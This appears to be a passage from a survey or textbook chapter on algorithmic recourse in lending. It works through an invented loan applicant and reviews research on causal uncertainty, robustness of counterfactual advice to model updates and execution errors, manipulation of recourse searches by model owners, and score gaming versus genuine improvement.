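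The researchers assumed the causal graph, fitted its equations by linear regression, and used the same equations to work out what each action would achieve. Nobody followed the advice, so the savings are what people would gain if the causal model were right. The cost is also still a distance, with all the weaknesses described in the previous section, and it ignores that the man may need the full $1,938.

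### Why data alone cannot supply the causal model

A lender's records may show that debt and late payments rise together. Debt could be causing the late payments, but late payments could also be causing debt, through fees and interest. Suppose each late payment adds £1,000 to the debt, and debt has no effect on late payments. The applicant who repays £6,000 still has four late payments a year later, scores −0.6 and is refused again.

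Causal graphs that imply the same statistical independences form a Markov equivalence class. Without further assumptions, observational data cannot show which graph in the class is correct. An experiment could help, such as one in which the lender pays off part of the debt of randomly chosen customers and sees whether they pay on time more often.

Even a perfect experiment would not show what an action does for a particular person. In a lending example adapted from Plečko and colleagues, the lender approves people with a savings score of at least 1. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for people who haven't taken a budgeting course, and an equally wide curve centred on 1 for people who have. In one model, the course adds one point to everyone's score. In another, it reverses people's positions, so that someone who would be 0.5 above average without it ends up 0.5 below average with it.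 Surveys and randomised trials would produce the same data under both models. Yet a person who scores 0.5 now would reach 1.5 and be approved under the first model, but stay at 0.5 and be refused under the second. A course that reverses everyone's position is far-fetched, but these data cannot rule it out, so we have to make an assumption about how courses work.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) generalises this kind of example. If the features a person acts on affect anything else, nobody can in general guarantee that the action will succeed without knowing the true equations, whatever data they have.

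### Advice from an uncertain causal model

The same paper proposes two ways to give good advice without a guarantee. Both assume that the causal graph is known, for example from experts, and that only the equations are uncertain.

One method assumes that hidden factors are normally distributed and additive. It averages over many possible equations that fit the data, which gives a range of outcomes for each action. The average outcome must clear the threshold by a chosen number of standard deviations. Suppose the lender estimates that each £3,000 repaid prevents one late payment, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Repaying £6,000 brings the applicant's expected score to exactly 0, so it has an even chance of working. If the lender wants a margin of two standard deviations, the applicant should repay £8,000, which is still £4,000 less than the standard advice.

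The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, instead of predicting the applicant's own result. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, both methods gave more reliable advice than methods that relied on a single best guess at the equations. The group-average method was the right choice when the effects of hidden factors were not simply added to those of the known factors.

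*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the causal graph is known. In its example, the data on a mortgage applicant can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph. The method lists every graph in the equivalence class, fits equations to each, and searches for the action that takes the least effort and works under all of them.

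Choosing the cheapest action that works under both causal graphs can lead back to the standard advice, as it does for the invented applicant. Repaying £6,000 is enough if debt causes late payments, but not if late payments cause debt. The cheapest action that works in both cases is to repay £12,000, which is the nearest counterfactual. Ignoring side effects was cautious here because the only uncertain side effect of repaying was helpful, but it would be reckless if a higher income might bring new debt.

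Requiring an action to work under every graph can leave people with no advice at all, so Li and colleagues also tried requiring success under only 80% of the graphs. One test used simulated data with 20 features, 20 possible graphs and 1,000 people:

| Requirement | People offered an action | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Works under at least 16 | 436 | 184 |

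The looser rule gave advice to 95 more people, but 67 fewer succeeded. It allowed an action to fail under four graphs, one of which could be the true graph. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a lender without access to the truth would have seen no sign that any would fail.

The looser rule did better in a partly synthetic loan study where applicants could change their education, income or loan amount, but not their savings directly. With eight candidate graphs, the strict rule found an action for only 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success under half the graphs raised this to 202, and more applicants actually succeeded. When applicants could also change their savings directly, both rules found an action for more than 90%.

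Li and colleagues assumed that the equivalence class of causal graphs was known and that no hidden factor influences two features at once. Lenders would have to estimate the class from data, and their estimate could leave out the true graph.

### Time and luck

The three-step calculation keeps a person's hidden factors fixed, as if they could relive the same year with less debt. Plečko and colleagues object that a second application happens later, when some of those factors have changed. In their example, a student scores 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1, and going to the teaching assistants' office hours adds one point. If nothing else changed, the student would be certain to pass the resit. But the score also depends on ability, which carries over, and on sleep and stress, which will be different next time. Under the example's equations, the chance of passing is therefore one half.

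The invented applicant has the same problem, because they had one fewer late payment than their debt predicted. If half of that difference was luck, they should expect 2.5 late payments after repaying £6,000, which would give an average score of −0.15.

Plečko and colleagues suggest learning from records of the same people before and after they act. These records would show how much a person's hidden factors stay the same, and could reveal that an assumed model is wrong. The long-term records that Barocas and colleagues want researchers to collect could be used for this.

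Side effects also take time, and a structural causal model doesn't represent this delay. On the day after repaying £6,000, the applicant still has four late payments on file and scores −0.6. Repaying £6,000 works only for someone who can wait a year, while repaying £12,000 works at once.

Beretta argues that causal recourse is biased towards features at the start of long causal chains, because changing them also improves the features that follow. In a partly synthetic version of the German Credit data, a change in education raised the credit outcome by 0.181 per unit of cost, against 0.137 for income. The search would therefore recommend more education, even though a degree takes years. Beretta wrote the equations for this test and gave education a strong effect on jobs and income. With the equations of an earlier loan study, the figures were 0.000 for education and 0.058 for income, so the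 bias depends on the causal equations used.

As a remedy, Beretta adds the waiting time along the causal chain to the cost, or sets a limit on how long the person can wait. Beretta assigned the waiting times by hand and assumed that the causal graph was known. The limit seems more practical, because applicants usually know when they need the money.

### Which uses need a causal model

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal relationships between variables. They acknowledge that treating variables as independent is naive, but argue, as they do for L1, that mistakes in different fields of a file can be independent. They also argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and interpret. A company would have to work out how, say, a patient's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect each other, then explain this to a lay audience, even though it might be irrelevant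 to the patient's question.

Their argument is right for correcting a file, and a causal model would give the wrong answer. Suppose the lender has recorded the applicant's debt as £15,000 when it is really £9,000. Correcting the entry doesn't remove any late payments, so the score rises only to −0.6 and the refusal stands. A causal search would have found a £6,000 reduction sufficient, because it assumes the applicant's debt really falls. A correction changes the record but not the person's circumstances, which is what x′ = x + δ describes. The mistakes may still be linked, since an account belonging to someone with the same name could add both debt and late payments to the file.

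Showing that a model uses a feature doesn't require a causal model. When the law school counterfactuals changed only a student's race and exam mark, they showed that the prediction depended directly on race. They could not show whether race also affected the students' grades and exam marks through earlier schooling. Supporting a complaint about that kind of disadvantage requires a causal model.

Advice about the future needs a causal model whenever the recommended change affects other features. Two of the three diabetes explanations from Wachter and colleagues change only a patient's insulin level, but giving a patient insulin also lowers their blood glucose, which is another input to the prediction model. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model could help doctors choose a treatment. They also aim to advise people on how to get a better result, and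 the defence that a feature can be changed alone to correct a data error does not cover that aim.

Lenders who want their advice to make people better borrowers must know how each action affects repayment as well as the credit score. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) treats advice aimed at real improvement as a separate category from causal recourse. Opening dummy credit card accounts can raise a score without making someone more likely to repay, as Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. They found that models which allow for the effects of actions on both repayment and the score reduce the incentive to manipulate features that don't cause repayment, but their method takes the causal effects as given.

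A lender without a reliable causal model can still help an applicant by describing a whole profile it would approve instead of a single change. It could tell the applicant, "We will approve you if, on the day you reapply, your debt is at most £3,000, your income is at least £30,000 and you have no more than four late payments." This is true however the features affect one another, because the decision depends only on the values in the file. The applicant, who knows why they pay late and what they would do with a raise, can then judge how changing one feature would affect the others. The promise holds only as long as the lender keeps the same rule.

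## The assumption that the decision rule stays the same

An applicant who can spare £250 a month needs four years to repay £12,000, and by then the lender may well have retrained its model. Barocas and colleagues listed a stable model among the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual advice. The nearest accepted profile depends on this assumption more than other accepted profiles do, because it passes by the smallest possible margin.

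### No room for error

When features can take any value, the nearest accepted profile lies on the decision boundary, because otherwise a small step back towards the applicant would give a nearer one. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) uses this argument to prove that a person who falls at all short of the recommended changes is still refused. The penalty form can even return a profile that falls short of the boundary, as an earlier section showed.

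After repaying £12,000, the invented applicant scores exactly 0. If retraining moves the weight on late payments from −0.30 to −0.32, the score becomes 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.3 − 1.28 = −0.08, and the lender refuses again. If the lender had asked for a score of 0.2, the applicant would have had to repay £14,000 but would still pass under the new weight, with a score of 0.12.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, prove a general version of this trade-off, in which nearer counterfactuals are more likely to fail after an update. Their proof assumes that the boundary is on average equally far away in both directions compared, so the more distant counterfactual lies deeper in the accepted region. Extra distance gives no protection without that extra depth. For example, the profile with four fewer late payments is 4 units from the applicant, compared with 2.4 for the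 repayment, but both score exactly 0. If the weight on debt moves from −0.10 to −0.11, both profiles fail, and the more distant one falls further short (−0.15 against −0.03).

### How often advice fails after an update

Rawal and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and generated advice from it. They then trained the same kind of model on a second dataset and measured the share of the advice that the new model rejected. The pairs of datasets were bail records from 1978 and 1980, student records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German Credit data before and after a correction. The table gives this share for the penalty method.

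| Model | Bail, two years later | Students, other country | German Credit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The models' accuracy did not predict whether their advice would fail. On the bail data, the logistic regression's accuracy rose from 94% to 95.4%, yet almost all of its advice failed. The integer programme of Ustun and colleagues did no better overall, with failure rates from 0% to 100%. Causal advice, which Rawal and colleagues could test only on German Credit, never failed under logistic regression but failed 96% of the time under a random forest. The student datasets have only about 125 records each, and few organisations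 would replace a model from one country with a model from another, so that column is weak evidence about routine updates.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested more routine changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network. Some versions had slightly different training data or a few wrong labels. Others had new starting weights, training settings or architectures, or small random changes to the finished weights. On average, a changed version gave a different prediction from its original on only about 3% of test cases. Yet the penalty method's advice still worked in 68% of cases on breast cancer data, 60% on wine quality, 59% on diabetes and 52% on HELOC, the home equity loan data. We should expect a rate near 50% for profiles on the boundary, since a small update is about as likely to move the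 boundary against the applicant as in their favour.

### Requiring approval from a whole set of models

The robust version of the search looks for a profile that every model in some set would accept:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in X, subject to f_θ(x′) ≥ 0 for every θ in Θ

Here θ stands for a model's weights, and Θ is the set of weights the lender might end up with. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) solves a penalty version of this problem with a method called ROAR. ROAR alternates between finding the weights in Θ that give the current x′ the worst outcome and adjusting x′ to improve its outcome under those weights. If the model isn't linear, ROAR first builds a linear approximation of it near the person's data.

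We can solve the robust problem for the applicant by hand. In the units from earlier sections, the weights are 0.4 per £10,000 of income, −0.5 per £5,000 of debt and −0.3 per late payment.

| What retraining may change | Repayment that still secures approval | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £12,000 | 2.4 |
| One weight, by up to 0.02 | £12,800 | 2.56 |
| Every weight, by up to 0.02 | £13,460 | 2.69 |
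| One weight, by up to 0.05 | £14,000 | 2.8 |
| Every weight, by up to 0.05 | None (clearing the whole debt leaves −0.05) | – |

When only one weight can change, the worst case is a change to the weight on late payments. A change in a weight is multiplied by the feature's value, and the applicant's four late payments are the largest value on file. The last row shows why robust advice tends to involve more features. Once the applicant has repaid all their debt, the rest of the margin can come only from more income or fewer late payments.

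In the 2021 experiments, ROAR's advice remained valid after model updates much more often than ordinary advice, but it required larger changes. The table compares ROAR with the integer programme on logistic regressions. Each cell gives the average L1 distance, then the share of advice that remained valid under the updated model.

| Update | Integer programme | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 0.85; 53% | 3.13; 94% |
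| Small-business loans, later years | 1.50; 16% | 3.14; 98% |
| Students, another school | 5.29; 43% | 10.88; 67% |

The 2021 paper says that ROAR does not substantially increase costs, but its advice was between two and nearly four times as far away.

Part of that drawback comes from the optimiser. The robust problem isn't convex even when the model is linear, so ROAR can return a poor solution. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) solves the problem exactly for linear scores. When the sum of the absolute changes to the weights is capped, the worst case puts the whole change on one weight. With d features there are only 2d such cases, one per weight and direction, and each is easy to solve. On logistic regressions, ROAR's total of prediction loss and weighted distance was 21% to 2,500% higher than this optimum. ROAR also tended to change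 every feature when the weight on distance was small, while the exact method changed only a few.

Kyaw and colleagues state their result for every norm except L∞, but their argument works only for L1. Under L2, the worst case spreads the change over all the weights. With an L2 limit of 0.05, the applicant who has repaid £14,000 could lose 0.05 × √(3² + 0.2² + 4²) ≈ 0.25 points instead of 0.20, and would be 0.05 short. The published experiments use L1, so they are unaffected.

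Kostrzewa and Zięba compared robust methods under the same 200 changes to each network. The table below gives some of their results on HELOC. The third column is the share of requests that produced advice which worked at first and still worked after the network changed, averaged over the changed networks. The distance is the MAD-weighted L1 distance per feature.

| Method | How it allows for change | Advice that kept working | Distance |
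|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | Not at all | 52% | 0.44 |
| APAS | Tests small random changes to the weights | 94% | 0.36 |
| ROAR | Assumes the worst weights near a linear approximation | 86% | 0.48 |
| Nearest real person | Not at all | 83% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | Tests 32 retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | Moves to where nearby scores are stable | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | The same, with a higher threshold | 100% | 1.37 |

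APAS beat the penalty method on both measures, so the penalty method must have missed the nearest profile, and the distance of 0.44 is larger than the true minimum. Near-certain survival required at least twice that distance, and RobX's strict setting added another 40% to the distance with no visible gain.

How often advice from APAS survives depends heavily on the type of change. APAS draws 1,378 random changes to the network's weights and tests whether the altered networks still approve the profile. If more than 0.5% of such networks would refuse it, the chance that all 1,378 approve it is below 0.995^1378, or about 0.1%. The guarantee covers only changes of the size that APAS samples. On the breast cancer data, its advice survived 94% of small changes to the weights but only 11% of retrainings from new starting weights. Separately trained networks can make similar predictions with very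 different weights. When Kostrzewa and Zięba made the sampling range 80 to 100 times as wide to cover such differences, APAS found no advice for any of the people they tried.

Recourse Bench supports the same conclusion. Ahmed and colleagues used seven robust methods to generate advice for a neural network trained on German Credit, then tested that advice on a network trained on the corrected data. Depending on the method, 34% to 100% of the advice still worked. On their Credit data with a linear model, ROAR changed all 20 encoded features, while the penalty method changed 7.7 on average. ROAR's counterfactuals were also about four times as far from the original inputs as the penalty method's.

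Much of the recent work concerns which models belong in Θ. A limit on the weights allows models that predict too badly for any lender to deploy. *ElliCE* (2026) instead looks for advice that holds across the models that fit the data almost equally well. The section on allowed profiles describes how such models disagree. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a group of models and lets the user set the minimum average probability of approval among them. Changing that minimum requires no retraining.

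Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, relax an earlier definition that required updated models to agree with the original on average. A lender that tightens its standards in a recession breaks that condition, because its new scores are lower for all applicants. Xu and Wu require only that the average gap between old and new scores is limited, and derive a probabilistic guarantee that weakens as the gap grows.

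### Advice that people carry out imprecisely

The applicant can also miss the target while the lender's rule stays the same. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, require the model to accept every profile in a region around x′:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′ + s) ≥ 0 for every error s in a set S

Suppose the applicant's income may end up £2,000 off target and their debt £1,000 off. The worst combination lowers the score by 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 points, so the applicant must aim to repay £13,800 instead of £12,000. The lender can then promise approval for any income from £28,000 to £32,000 with any debt from £200 to £2,200, as long as there are no more late payments.

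Because S contains infinitely many errors, the method adds them to a list one at a time. It starts with an empty list and finds the ordinary answer, a debt of £3,000. It then searches for the most damaging error, here £2,000 less income and £1,000 more debt, adds it to the list and solves again. The new answer is a debt of £1,200. No error in S can undo it, so the search stops. Maragno and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks.

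They also show that this protection does not extend to changes in the model. If the late-payment weight moves to −0.35, the applicant at the centre of the region scores −0.02, because the change subtracts 0.05 points for each of four late payments.

Virgolin and Fracaros separate the features a person is told to change from those they are told to keep the same. A person can always repair a setback in a feature they are changing by going further in the same direction. If a £1,000 car repair goes on credit, the applicant has to repay £1,000 more. A setback in the other features may be impossible to reverse. One new late payment takes 0.30 off the score, and the applicant can make that up only by clearing the last £3,000 of debt. After a second late payment, no repayment would be enough. Sparse advice tells people to keep most features the same, so it exposes them to more setbacks that they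 cannot undo.

A nearer counterfactual can therefore be the worse choice. In one of their medical examples, treating a vitamin deficiency has a cost of 3 and a possible setback of 2.5, while treating blood pressure has a cost of 4 and a possible setback of 1. With setbacks included, the total is 5.5 for the vitamin deficiency and 5 for blood pressure.

To see how often ordinary searches find robust counterfactuals by chance, Virgolin and Fracaros annotated five datasets with how much each feature might drift, such as savings ending up 10% below plan. They then compared the best ordinary counterfactual with the best one that allowed for drift in every feature. With random forests, the two matched to within 5% of each feature's range for 54% of cases in the housing data, 27% in credit, 26% in factory productivity, 6% in recidivism and none in income. When setbacks did occur, recovering could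 take much more extra effort with an ordinary counterfactual than with a robust one, or be impossible. The researchers chose the sizes of the drift themselves, so the percentages depend on their judgement.

### Searches that the model's owner can mislead

*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists a third kind of robustness, besides robustness to new models and to imprecise execution, which requires that similar people get similar advice. Gradient searches can fail this requirement because they stop at a local minimum, and two almost identical starting points may lead to different minima.

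*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest owner could exploit this weakness. The paper describes neural networks for which the average recourse distance looked similar for two groups, such as men and women refused credit, so an auditor comparing them would see little wrong. But a slight, fixed change to the favoured group's records, such as adding half a year to a man's age, led the same search to much nearer counterfactuals. Across four search methods and two datasets, the change reduced the recourse distance by a factor of about 2 to 20, and the manipulation barely affected the networks' accuracy. The owner needs to know which search the auditor will use, and the paper tested only neural networks. The invented lender could not do this, since its linear score gives every search the same minimum.

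They tested three safeguards on a dataset about crime in American communities:

- Adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the hidden advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times.
- Letting the search change fewer features also reduced it, but leaves people with fewer routes to approval.
- Using a smaller network reduced it too, but with a quarter of the parameters accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

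They also call for searches that guarantee optimality. An exact solver such as MACE does not follow the gradient, so it cannot get stuck in a misleading local minimum. An auditor who compares groups by distance, as in the recourse fairness studies described earlier, has good reason to use an exact solver when the model is small enough.

### Raising the score or becoming a better borrower

A lender could spare applicants the extra distance by promising to judge them under the old rule for, say, two years. Rawal and colleagues warn that lenders lose credibility when they fail to honour their advice. But the lender can afford this promise only if people who follow the advice repay their loans, and the optimisation problem does not include repayment, since its constraint, f(x′) ≥ 0, applies only to the score.

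As with the dummy credit cards in the previous section, the applicant could raise the score without becoming a better borrower, for example by repaying the £12,000 with an unrecorded loan from a sister. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2022), argue that recommending such actions amounts to recommending that people fool the model. They change the constraint:

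minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A, subject to P(the person repays after A) ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen level of confidence. The search then needs the causal knowledge about repayment described in the previous section.

Advice that only raises the score can also stop working once people follow it, because they end up in the data for the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* calls advice performatively valid if the best updated model still accepts everyone whose recourse worked under the old one, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. Suppose the lender's threshold corresponds to a 75% chance of repayment, and people who borrow from relatives to reach it repay only 60% of the time. At the threshold, even a few such borrowers pull the average below 75%, and an accurate retrained model will refuse that profile. If the lender had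 recommended a profile with a usual repayment rate of 80%, the average would stay at 75% or above until such borrowers made up more than a quarter of the people with that profile.

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024) argues that even advice that improves people's prospects can lead to more wrong decisions, because it moves them to where outcomes are most uncertain. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 applicants who each have a 30% chance. About 30 of those refusals are mistakes. If all 100 applicants follow advice to make the smallest change that would get them approved, and their chances really rise to 50%, about 50 of the approvals are mistakes.

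That count weights a missed good borrower and a default equally. The advice also produced about 50 repaid loans where there had been none, and whether these outweigh 50 defaults depends on how much a default harms the borrower. A score well above the threshold would protect applicants if the model is retrained, and it would reduce defaults if whatever raised the score also raised the chance of repayment.
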